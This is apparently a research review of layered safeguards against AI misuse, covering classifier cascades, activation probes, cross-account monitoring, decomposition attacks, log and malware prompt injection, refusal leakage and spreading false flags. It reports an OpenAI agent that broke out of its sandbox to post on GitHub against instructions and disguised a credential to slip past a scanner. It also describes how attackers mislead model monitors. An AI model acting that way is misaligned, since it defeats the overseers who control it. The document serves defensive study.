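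Correlated failure weakens a parallel pair but helps a cascade. If both classifiers miss exactly the same attacks, the parallel pair's detection rate falls from 99% to 90%, while the cascade's rises from 81% to 90%. A second layer can catch attacks the first one misses only if the developer lets it read that traffic.

The usual remedy is to give the first stage a low threshold for flagging requests. If it flagged 99% of harmful requests instead of 90%, the cascade in the example would catch about 89%, nearly as many as the second classifier could catch alone. Anthropic set its first stage to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal red-teaming data. The false alarms were acceptable because the second stage cleared most of them. In a parallel arrangement, a classifier that flagged 10% of traffic would block all of that traffic.

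### Probes and classifiers

The last system in the table replaces the small first-stage classifier with a probe. When the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. Two moderately high scores can therefore together trigger a block, and a low classifier score can cancel a false alarm from the probe. But if the probe gives an attack a low score, the classifier never scores it.

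Anthropic tested this system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the original classifiers in 2025. But in their own comparison, the original pair refused only 0.073%, and the two-stage cascade refused fewer requests than the new system. The clearest improvement is in compute, which fell about fortyfold from the single exchange classifier. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, and 1.7 would be expected at the cascade's rate, so the test can't show that adding the probe made the system harder to beat.

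A separate test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming gives better evidence that probes add something. Anthropic set each detector or pair of detectors to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats, then counted how many attacks succeeded. Averaging the scores of a probe and a Haiku 4.5 classifier worked substantially better than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging the Haiku classifier's scores with those of a second text classifier, which used far more compute than the probe. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the second text classifier's did.

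This fits the results for rules and model judges, where adding a different kind of layer helped more than adding another of the same kind. It is more surprising here because the probe and the classifiers learned from the same training examples. Anthropic chose the weights for each pair using the test data, which favored the pairs, though equal weights did almost as well. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so nobody had tried to mislead the probe and the classifier at once.

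Google DeepMind reached a similar result with a different kind of cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested probes that check prompts for signs of cyberattacks. The probe clears a prompt if its score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends it to a language model if the score is in between. The probe can therefore catch an attack that the language model would have missed. Anthropic's arrangement allows this only when the combined score is high enough.

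The cascade consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts, at about one fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on every prompt. It also had a lower error rate than Flash alone, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse. But the error bars overlap widely, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

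The probe and Flash might work well together because, when tested separately, each did better on a different kind of jailbreak. The probe missed 2.4% of prompts that used publicly known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. On jailbreaks that another model had written for the test, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues don't report how often both missed the same prompt, which a developer would need to know before running the two in parallel. They also warn that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

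### From single steps to whole tasks

An exchange classifier can still miss harm that develops over hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI gave to some of its staff, built to work alone for very long periods. In one benchmark test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results on the public code site GitHub, following the benchmark's instructions. Publishing code is normal for a programming agent, so a check that didn't have the Slack-only instruction could have approved it.

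In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential. OpenAI uses this case to show that each step can look acceptable while the sequence does not. But the model had written, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting round the scanner. A monitor that read the reasoning alongside that one action might have caught it, so the case is stronger evidence for giving a monitor more context than for giving it a longer history.

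OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the full sequence of the model's actions so far and, like Astra's monitor, can pause the session. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out.

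The replays are encouraging but hard to evaluate, because OpenAI gives no detection rates or false positive rates and says the model would not necessarily attempt the same misbehaviour in each replay. OpenAI also describes the first version of the monitor as deliberately conservative, and has since been adjusting it to interrupt users less often.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained at the AI company Reflection AI. For each token (a word or part of a word), the probe updates a small memory of what came before, so its score depends on earlier messages as well as the current one. It detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in long agent sessions, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text.

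The probe was trained on over a million labelled passages, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead came from memory. Alfano and colleagues also allowed it to flag up to 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions. A detector has many more chances to raise a false alarm over an entire session than in a single exchange, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%. But a service that interrupted one in twenty long tasks would annoy a lot of honest users.

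### Campaigns spread over many accounts

A monitor that reads one agent's whole trajectory still can't connect it with activity in other accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers' software divided the work among many Claude agents, and each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

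*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as evidence for linking separate sessions, stating that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from several of them. Anthropic's own description is less specific. The company says the attack's "sustained nature" triggered detection, then describes ten days in which investigators mapped the operation and banned accounts as they found them. This supports keeping a history, but an unusual volume of activity in one account could have raised the first alarm.

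*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a clearer example. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude against its terms. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is an ordinary request. The pattern became clear only when variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

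Anthropic linked the accounts through evidence such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and network addresses, which a classifier that examines one exchange at a time would not have. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still under way, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

This is strong evidence that pooling signals across accounts can reveal misuse that is invisible in each exchange. But these campaigns were unusually easy to notice because distillation requires a huge number of similar requests. Someone who needs only five answers leaves much less evidence to pool.

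Fraud can also be hard to recognise from the conversation alone. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes a company that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-playing service. It was fraud because the apps told their users they were talking to humans, but that fact lay outside the conversations. An exchange classifier with perfect judgement could therefore have approved nearly all of the exchanges.

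### What linking accounts adds in experiments

To measure the benefit of linking accounts, Brown and colleagues simulated attackers who split a hacking exercise among several accounts, and hid these conversations in recorded traffic from ordinary coding and web agents. An ordinary monitor scored each request for suspicion using only the current conversation. The pooled monitor started with the same scores but grouped similar requests from different accounts. When enough suspicion had built up in a group, a language model read its most suspicious conversations together and decided whether to refuse the current request.

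With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the pooled monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a false positive rate of 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the pooled monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, both at a false positive rate of about 1.5%. Catching 85% of attacks at this ratio raised the false positive rate to 4.3% for the pooled monitor and 9% for the ordinary one.

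These are useful gains, and only about 1% of requests waited noticeably longer. But even a false positive rate of 1.5% would be far too high for a large service. Harmful conversations also probably make up much less than 1% of real traffic, and Brown and colleagues report that the advantage of pooling shrinks as the amount of harmless traffic grows very large.

The pooled monitor caught repeated jailbreak attempts as well as divided tasks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt in different accounts. Its developers had not expected this benefit. In these tests, the monitor flagged more requests when more related activity had accumulated in other sessions. Adding text from the same conversation helped up to about 8,000 tokens, then made little difference. A developer who can give a monitor only limited context might therefore gain more from a few related sessions than from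 a very long transcript.

### When a service cannot tell which accounts belong together

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is much more pessimistic. It considers attackers who use accounts the service cannot link, then combine the answers elsewhere, and it assumes that honest users ask for the same things. A monitor may then know exactly what each request provides but not whether one person will receive all the answers. If the records look identical whether the requests came from one attacker or several strangers, any monitor that relies on those records has to treat both situations the same way.

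Sun and colleagues calculate how well even an ideal monitor could do. To stop a divided task, it only has to block one of the necessary requests. But because it can't distinguish the attacker's request from an honest user's, it has to block both. If the attacker gets one attempt at each request, the lowest possible attack success rate is

1 − B / D

Here B is the maximum number of honest lookalike requests the service will block, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks that took 365 requests in total. With one honest lookalike for each request, stopping every task would require blocking 91 of the 365 lookalikes, or about 25%, so D is 91. If the service will block only 1% of them, B is 3.65 and at least 96% of the attacks succeed.

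Sun and colleagues also tested eight practical defences, using up to 11,393 lookalikes. They set limits on how much a defence could refuse, at 1% of the lookalikes and 0.5% of unrelated requests. In the main test, the best defence within both limits let 97.6% of the attacks succeed, and a version of Brown and colleagues' monitor stopped none. *TwinGate* (2026), an earlier paper also led by Sun, had reported that its method of linking requests without user information clearly beat three alternatives. In the new test, settings of that method that met the lookalike limit refused 43% to 63% of unrelated requests.

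Three idealised monitors show that the missing information was who was combining the answers. Each monitor knew exactly what every request provided. The first kept a single record for all users, and it stopped every attack but refused 22% of the lookalikes. The second kept a separate record for each account or group of accounts that the service could recognise, and it refused no lookalikes but stopped no attacks. The third also knew who was combining the answers, and it stopped every attack without refusing any honest requests.

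So for this kind of attack, knowing which accounts belong to the same person matters more than understanding the requests better. Recognising familiar users is a partial substitute. When honest users kept returning through recognisable accounts and attackers used new ones, an ideal monitor could stop all attacks limited to one attempt while refusing about 0.8% of lookalikes. But if attackers could retry, their calculated success rate rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Sun and colleagues suggest stronger identity checks, payment requirements and rate limits, which would make it harder to open new accounts and try repeatedly. Here, rate limits address a problem that a better classifier can't solve.

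The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different conditions. Brown and colleagues' attackers left similar traces in different accounts, and few of the harmless requests closely resembled the attackers'. Sun and colleagues deliberately removed both of these advantages for the defender. Real attackers probably fall somewhere in between, and the distillation campaigns show that even well-funded attackers can use the same payment methods across accounts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that public data doesn't show how often real accounts can be linked, or how often honest users make the same requests as attackers.

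None of this work measures how many more attacks a live service catches when it links accounts. Anthropic's cases from real traffic have no comparison group, and the two experiments that do have one use constructed traffic. A provider could measure this by running two monitors on the same live traffic, one with access to linked accounts and one without, and letting neither block anything. Investigators could then review a sample of alerts without knowing which monitor had raised them. The provider would also have to plant some test attacks, because reviewing alerts can't reveal what both monitors missed.

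## Can an attacker exploit the links between layers?

A monitor that reads many conversations together can catch more attacks, but attackers write some of what it reads. They can put misleading text in the records that layers share, take over the system that collects those records, or learn from refusals how to get past each layer. Intruders have used logs and monitoring platforms to break into ordinary computer networks, but the evidence on AI safeguards comes mostly from experiments.

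### Hostile text in shared records

Much of what a defender's log contains comes from outside. When somebody fails to log in to a website, for example, the site may record the username they typed. This practice led to an emergency in December 2021 because of a flaw in Log4j, a library that many Java programs use to write their logs. According to *Mitigating Log4Shell and Other Log4j-Related Vulnerabilities*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, the library acted on certain text instead of just storing it, and an attacker could use this to run code on the server. The attacker only had to get the text logged, so a failed login could be enough, as the trade publication EC MEA explained. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, called the Log4j flaws "the most severe" of her career, according to The Record's *Five Eyes issue joint advisory for defending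 against Log4Shell*.

Programmers could fix Log4j with an update, but nobody has a comparable fix for language models, which receive instructions and evidence as one stream of text. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested how easily text in a log can mislead a model working as a security analyst. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, received invented logs of attacks with misleading text in one field, and had to label each log, summarise it or recommend a response. Commands to ignore its instructions rarely worked, but false claims of authority made it label 68% of the attacks harmless, and text that imitated the format of a finished analysis corrupted 96% of its summaries.

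Pandey and Bhujang then tried several defences, such as marking the log fields as untrusted and allowing only a fixed set of answers. The strongest defence cut the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. These averages include two kinds of text that hardly ever worked. For the two effective kinds, the success rate fell from about half to about a quarter.

The strongest defence was the fixed set of answers, which resembles the fixed-format messages that nuclear regulators require. Such messages keep hostile text from reaching the next layer, but they lose some context. A layer that has already read the hostile text can also still send the wrong verdict.

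The results for summaries are the most worrying for pooling, because Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse in summaries of individual interactions. The misled summaries usually left the attack out or played it down, and rarely described it as harmless, so a later layer that received only the summary would find nothing odd in it. A newer model might do better, but Pandey and Bhujang's attackers also didn't try to adapt to the defences.

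In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on real malware. They added a cover story that presented malicious programs as legitimate security products, without changing what the programs did. Gemini 2.5 Pro had called 35 of the original Windows programs malicious. With the cover story, it called 30 of them harmless, although direct commands to do so had changed none of its verdicts. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 called none of these programs harmless, but rated 71% and 43% of them as less than malicious. The 71% overstates the cover story's effect, because GPT-5.5 Pro had rated some of the programs only suspicious without it.

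The same change also hid 10 of 39 programs from Windows Defender, a conventional antivirus program that doesn't interpret the story. The added material probably changed the file features that Defender looks for. One change can therefore weaken two very different layers for unrelated reasons.

Warning Gemini not to trust claims inside the 35 files cut the number it classified as harmless from 29 to 15. Choi and colleagues recommend that ordinary software check such claims first, for example by verifying a digital signature, and tell the model which ones are true. They didn't test this, but it makes sense for AI safeguards too. A monitor should get a user's status as a licensed penetration tester from a verified customer record, not from the user's own messages. The provider would then have to verify its customers, and honest users who haven't been verified would get less benefit of the doubt.

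Isolation can't remove this danger, because every monitor has to read something the user wrote, but pooling can widen it. When a monitor reads twenty accounts together, hostile text from one could affect its verdict on the other nineteen, whereas reading them one at a time limits the effect to the account containing the text. A provider could have the model score each conversation separately and combine the scores with ordinary arithmetic, but the model might then miss a plan that makes sense only when it reads the conversations together.

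Attackers may also try to forge or delete records. Layers can sign their messages cryptographically, so the receiver can confirm who sent them, and can write to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's guide for organisations under attack, recommends protecting the integrity of incident records and preserving evidence of where they came from. Signatures and append-only logs can't establish that an entry is true. Signatures also require the developer to issue, protect and replace keys, and an append-only log makes it harder to delete private data or correct a mistake.

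### A compromised central platform

Organisations use SolarWinds' Orion software to monitor and manage their networks. Because it needs access to so many systems, administrators commonly gave it "pervasive privileges", according to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*. In 2020, hackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service put malicious code into Orion. The code carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, so it looked like any other release from the company. The wider hacking campaign had begun by March, but CISA didn't order federal agencies to disconnect Orion until December 13.

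The signature didn't protect anyone because it confirmed only that the software came from SolarWinds, which it did. Authenticated messages between safeguard layers have the same weakness. They keep an outsider from forging a classifier's flags, but an intruder who controls the classifier can still send false ones.

In some networks the attackers could also create valid login tokens, which email, file storage and other services accepted. This was a common-cause failure, since those services all relied on the same source of identity.

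CISA advised organisations that rebuilt Orion to give its accounts as few privileges as possible, and to give copies running on their own premises no access to their cloud accounts. But it also wanted the logs from Orion and the surrounding network kept together for at least 180 days in a separate central system, so that the software with power over the network would not control the evidence.

A central analyst that can read every AI safeguard layer but edit none follows the same principle. This arrangement slows the response, because the analyst has to ask a person or another system to act while an attack continues. The developer also has more credentials to manage.

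Nelson and colleagues describe a similar tradeoff for outside security providers. A provider can detect an attack sooner than any one customer because it can compare events across all its customers. But it often has privileged access to their systems, so customers also have to plan for an attack on the provider.

A developer sometimes needs to relax a safeguard, for example to restore an account after a false alarm. Requiring two layers to approve the change makes it harder for attackers to exploit. Suppose each layer wrongly approves 5% of attackers' requests and wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both approvals cuts wrongful approvals to 0.25% but raises wrongful rejections to almost 10%. If their wrongful approvals correlate at 0.43, like the misses of Yang's Haiku and Opus judges, wrongful approvals fall only to about 2.3%. The second approval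 should therefore come from a different kind of layer with its own credentials, such as one that checks identity records instead of the conversation.

### Intruders on the response call

People responding to an attack also share information, and attackers look for it. CISA found hackers targeting the email accounts of IT and incident response staff. Scattered Spider is a criminal group that often gets into large companies by posing as employees to the help desk. The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory that seven agencies from four countries updated in July 2025, reports that the group searches victims' Slack, Microsoft Teams and email for discussion of its intrusion. Its members also frequently join the calls where staff plan their response, probably to learn how the defenders are hunting them.

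This is why responders keep an out-of-band channel, which MITRE's *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2024) defines as one that doesn't depend on the network that may be compromised. It could be an encrypted phone line or a secure messaging app. CISA recommended such channels, and a list of whom to call, to organisations responding to the 2020 attacks.

A messaging app isn't a separate channel if staff sign in with their usual company login, because an intruder who has stolen that login can sign in too. Staff also have to set up a separate channel and practise using it before they need it. During an incident, colleagues without access to it can't help, and decisions made there may never reach the company's normal records.

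Another reason for AI developers to keep a separate channel is that the intruder might be their own agent. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, had instructions to post its results on Slack. An agent that can read staff messages about its behaviour can find out what staff have noticed without breaking into anything. Alerts about an agent should therefore go somewhere it can't read.

### What a refusal reveals

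Every refusal gives its recipient some information. If an attacker can tell which layer blocked a request, they can work on that layer alone. In the earlier example of two independent layers, this cut the number of attempts needed from about 100 to about 20. *STACK* (2025) describes an attack that defeats a set of safeguards one component at a time. The researchers developed it after the best ordinary attack they tried failed against one of their classifiers.

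The usual defence is to give every refusal the same wording and about the same delay, whichever layer triggers it. Anthropic departs from this when it tells Fable 5 users that a weaker model has answered. Customers deserve to know which model they are getting, but an attacker can also learn from the notice that a classifier has flagged the request.

Uniform refusals can make a service less useful. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with an AI agent working for a user while an attacker tried to redirect it. A guardrail model approved or rejected each of the agent's actions and sent a message after every rejection. The attacker could read these messages and adapt.

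| Message after a rejection | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanation | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Explanation, with a guardrail trained against an attacker | 31.1% | 68.4% |

Ordinary explanations helped the attacker far more than the user. The trained guardrail did much better, but its training had also changed which actions it rejected. In a separate test, Man and colleagues kept the trained guardrail's decision rules and changed only the message. Replacing the fixed refusal with the trained explanations raised task completion from 60.1% to 86.1%, while the attacker's success rate stayed at about 22%.

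In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment to match a landlord's notice, but the notice contains hidden instructions to change the recipient too. If the guardrail explains its rule for accepting new recipients, the attacker learns what evidence to fake. If it reports only that the user asked to change the amount and not the recipient, the agent can still adjust the payment and the attacker learns little.

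The guardrail can do this because it has a protected copy of the user's request. If the user is the attacker, it has no honest request to refer back to, and Man and colleagues' comparison of messages didn't include that case. So a chatbot provider that suspects its own users still has good reason to give the same refusal every time, while an agent that someone other than the user is trying to hijack can safely receive a more helpful message.

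A developer can send uniform refusals and still record privately which layer produced each one. A developer who records only that the service refused could keep paying for a guardrail that blocks nothing. In the tests in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), when the guardrail read what the attacker had sent, it produced 41% to 45% of the refusals credited to it. When the attack arrived through a channel the guardrail didn't read, the model behind it produced all the refusals. The 99% in the title came from giving the guardrail the original harmful request, which it would not have in real use.

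### Counting refusals across layers

Uniform refusals force an attacker to make more attempts, but those extra attempts are a useful warning only if the layers count them together. Suppose each of seven layers raises an alarm when it refuses the same account ten times in a day. An attacker could collect nine refusals from each layer, 63 in total, without setting off an alarm. A shared count would raise the alarm at the tenth refusal. Complete isolation therefore helps an attacker who tests the layers one after another.

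Computer systems already count failed password attempts this way, and the FBI's advisory recommends locking accounts after several failed logins. Man and colleagues' guardrail also records its earlier decisions, which helps it stay consistent when an attacker tries another route to the same goal.

A shared count needs only one number per account, so it gives an attacker no way to pass hostile text to another layer. But honest users whose work touches several sensitive subjects will also reach ten refusals sooner, and an attacker can spread the attempts over many accounts. An attacker with a customer's stolen key could also trigger refusals until the service locked the customer out. A high count should therefore lead to a review before a ban.

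### Which links carry the most risk

Developers can compare links by asking what an attacker who controlled the sending end could do at the other end. The most dangerous links let one component change or disable several others, as a central platform's administrator credentials do. An intruder who captures just one such link can defeat many layers. The evidence for this danger is also the strongest, because attackers exploited such access in the SolarWinds attack and a similar path in the TRITON attack.

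Links that let a layer relax another safeguard are almost as dangerous if that layer reads text from the attacker, because the attacker can exploit them by misleading a model, without breaking in. OpenAI's auto-review has a link of this kind. A written summary can have the same effect if a monitor reads it instead of the original conversation, because the monitor won't see an attack that the summary leaves out.

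Detailed refusals are less dangerous because they give an attacker information but no control. Flags that can only make another layer stricter, and shared counts of refusals, are the least likely to let an attack through. However, an attacker can still forge them to lock out honest users.

A monitor can pool signals and look for patterns across accounts without the power to change or relax any other layer. Developers can therefore remove that power, which creates the most dangerous links between layers, and keep most of the extra detection.

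## Do mistakes spread when layers share signals?

Even without an attack, mistakes can spread between layers in three main ways. If one layer wrongly flags a user, other layers can become more sensitive to that user. A reviewer who sees an earlier verdict can lean towards it. And if several layers depend on one component, its failure can disable them all or make them all block at once.

### How one false flag leads to others

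Consider an illustrative example. An innocent user sends 1,000 requests a month, and each has a 0.1% chance of triggering a false flag. The service bans any account that collects three flags in a month. The user can expect one flag a month on average, so if the flags are independent, the chance of three or more is about

1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + ½) ≈ 8%

Now suppose the first flag goes on the account's record and leads the other layers to lower their thresholds, so that each later request has a 1% chance of a false flag. An innocent user's chance of being banned rises to about 55%. About 63% of innocent users get a first flag in either case. The service then bans about 13% of those users without the link between layers and about 86% with it.

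The 0.1% rate is plausible, since Anthropic's combined probe and classifier flagged 0.05% of real traffic. The ban rule is harsher than most companies would want, because even with an 8% monthly risk of a ban, more than 60% of such users would lose their accounts within a year.

A flagged account is more likely than an unflagged one to belong to an attacker, and a developer might defend the lower thresholds on that basis. But in the earlier example with three detectors, one flag raised the probability of harm to only 0.3%. If the service tightened its thresholds after every such flag, about 997 of every 1,000 cases would be harmless.

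One remedy is to count towards a ban only the flags that would have occurred at the ordinary threshold. The other layers could still block more of the user's requests, but the chance of a ban would return to 8%. Another remedy is to let the lower thresholds expire. If they lasted for only 50 requests after each flag, the chance of a ban would be about 23%. The flags should expire too, because otherwise nearly every user in the example would collect three within a year, even if the layers shared nothing but the flag count.

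### Flags that linger in AI services

A classifier's mistake can spread in a mild way in Claude. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that after a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers and stays on for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Even then, the text that triggered the classifier is still in the conversation and may trigger it again. Anthropic suggests editing the message before trying again. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

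In the best-documented case of wrongful rerouting in 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would affect many harmless ones. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Until the August update, people who asked about lab results or symptoms could get answers from a weaker model instead. Rerouting can make answers worse. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on one test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may also have been harder.

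This was mostly one layer repeating the same mistake, so it is weak evidence that mistakes spread between layers. But users could at least see the switch. Fable 5 also had safeguards against some AI development work that were at first hidden from users, who couldn't report a wrong restriction they didn't know about. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and decided to make these safeguards visible.

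OpenAI has received similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* warned that safeguards might affect legitimate security work while the company adjusted them, and offered some users a way to apply for broader access. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, describes flags that followed an account into unrelated sessions and sometimes blocked the verification that could have lifted the restrictions, which would make a mistaken flag harder to correct. Vaughan writes a personal blog and relies heavily on users' bug reports, so this is weaker evidence than the companies' own documents.

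### The father whose account Google closed

The clearest case of a spreading mistake comes from photo storage. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) reports that a San Francisco father it calls Mark photographed his toddler's swollen genitals in February 2021, and that the family sent pictures to a doctor at a nurse's request. Mark's phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where a classifier built to recognise new images of child abuse flagged them. Google disabled his account two days after he took the photos.

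Google has a human moderator check the flagged image. If the moderator agrees with the classifier, Google locks the account, searches it for more abusive material and reports the user to a national clearinghouse, as US law requires. When reviewers searched Mark's account, they found a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Google also considered a problem. Mark didn't remember the video, but thought it was probably a private family moment.

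Mark then lost the things that depended on the account, including his email and photos. Google was also his phone company, so he lost his number, and without it he couldn't receive the security codes for his accounts elsewhere. A police investigator tried to contact him but couldn't reach him by phone or email. The investigator, who had access to all the information Google held on Mark, concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore his account. A father in Houston lost his account in similar circumstances the same week, and police cleared him after he showed them his messages to the pediatrician.

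Google accused Mark a second time based on the same records that led the police to clear him. Its staff looked through his entire collection of family and friend photos, according to EFF, a digital rights group, so a lack of information doesn't explain its decision. More likely, Google was searching for further abusive material, a search that could add to the suspicion but not easily reduce it, while the police had to decide whether there was an innocent explanation. A provider that pools an account's records after a flag should therefore ask its reviewers to look for innocent explanations as well as further abusive material.

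The Times found only two such cases, while Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021. The cases are good evidence of how a mistake can spread, but not of how often this happens.

### Reviewers who know the first verdict

Google's moderators examined photos that a classifier had already flagged, and the flag may have made it harder for them to see an innocent explanation. Psychologists call this influence of an earlier judgement anchoring. An AI reviewer could have the same problem if its input includes another layer's verdict or its own earlier verdicts.

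Anchoring can remove much of the benefit of a second opinion. If two independent reviewers each wrongly uphold 10% of false flags, both will uphold the same false flag 1% of the time. If the second reviewer instead copies the first reviewer's decision in half of cases, that rises to 5.5%.

The usual remedy is a blind second review, in which the reviewer sees the request and its context but not the first verdict. Reviewers may still guess that any case they receive is suspicious, so the provider should mix in some cases that no layer has flagged. This takes reviewers' time, but it also lets the provider measure how often they flag harmless users.

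OpenAI has taken a similar precaution with auto-review, Codex's AI reviewer. Navigara's *Charley Cunningham*, a page about one programmer's contributions to Codex, quotes the description of a March 2026 change that made the reviewer reuse one session for many checks to save time. The change also cleared the session's history before each check so that earlier decisions would "not leak into later approvals". Auto-review still stops an agent after repeated denials, but a simple counter can do this without giving the reviewer that history.

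### Context can clear a false flag

Advocates of pooling reply that shared information also protects honest users, because context can explain an odd request. For example, Auto-review may approve a risky-looking action that the user explicitly requested. When Trębacz and colleagues tested it on a sample of actions that OpenAI staff had approved, it approved 99.1% of them. Its false positive rate on that sample was under 1% if the staff were right, but Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes approve commands they don't fully understand.

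Clearing false flags early can reduce wrongful bans by a larger percentage than it reduces flags. The innocent user in the earlier example, who sends 1,000 requests a month, can expect one false flag a month. If a reviewer with more context clears 80% of false flags before they reach the account's record, the user can expect 0.2 a month, and the chance of collecting three falls from 8% to about 0.1%. This prevents almost 99% of the wrongful bans.

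The benefit is smaller if the reviewer keeps misjudging the same people, such as a toxicologist whose questions all look alarming. If it cleared every flag for 80% of users and none for the rest, 1.6% of users would still lose their accounts each month. The reviewer might also clear some attackers, so it matters who can write the context it reads.

This is a strong reply, but it mainly supports sharing the original evidence. A reviewer can learn from a user's conversation history that the user is a toxicologist, but has little reason to disagree if they receive only the message "high risk". This is another reason to let layers share evidence but judge it separately.

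### What Anthropic's ban figures reveal

AI companies publish little about how often they punish honest users. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives totals for bans and appeals in the first half of 2026, and an earlier edition covers the previous six months. The percentages in the table are calculated from those totals.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
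| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes per ban, or it may have become more willing to correct them. The increase in bans could reflect more users, more fake accounts or stricter detection. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or supported-region rules, and it doesn't publish a breakdown by reason.

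The 42,000 overturned bans are roughly a minimum for the number of mistakes, since some honest users never appeal and some valid appeals fail. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were overturned, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. That is probably far too high, because honest users have more reason to appeal than people running fake accounts in bulk. But the range is too wide to tell whether Anthropic's enforcement is accurate.

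These figures also don't give a false positive rate, the share of honest accounts that Anthropic bans. They leave out users who kept their accounts but had harmless requests blocked or rerouted, and they can't show whether shared signals caused any of the mistakes. Anthropic could learn much more by giving a random sample of bans a blind second review. If 2% of its bans were wrong, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 40 mistakes.

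### An update that crashed millions of computers

A shared component can spread a mistake much faster than a flag can. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike updated the software that protects its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million of them.

CrowdStrike's update contained new rules for detecting suspicious behaviour. One rule required the company's software to examine a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20, and the attempt to read the missing one crashed the computer. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the mismatch got through several layers of testing because earlier tests had accepted any value for the 21st input, and the tool that checked new rules was built on the wrong assumption that all 21 inputs would be there.

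The Stack reported that CrowdStrike released new software versions in stages, but not new detection rules. CrowdStrike now tests new rules on a small group of computers, then releases them to progressively larger groups. At each stage it checks for crashes and sudden increases in false positives, and it can withdraw the update if something goes wrong.

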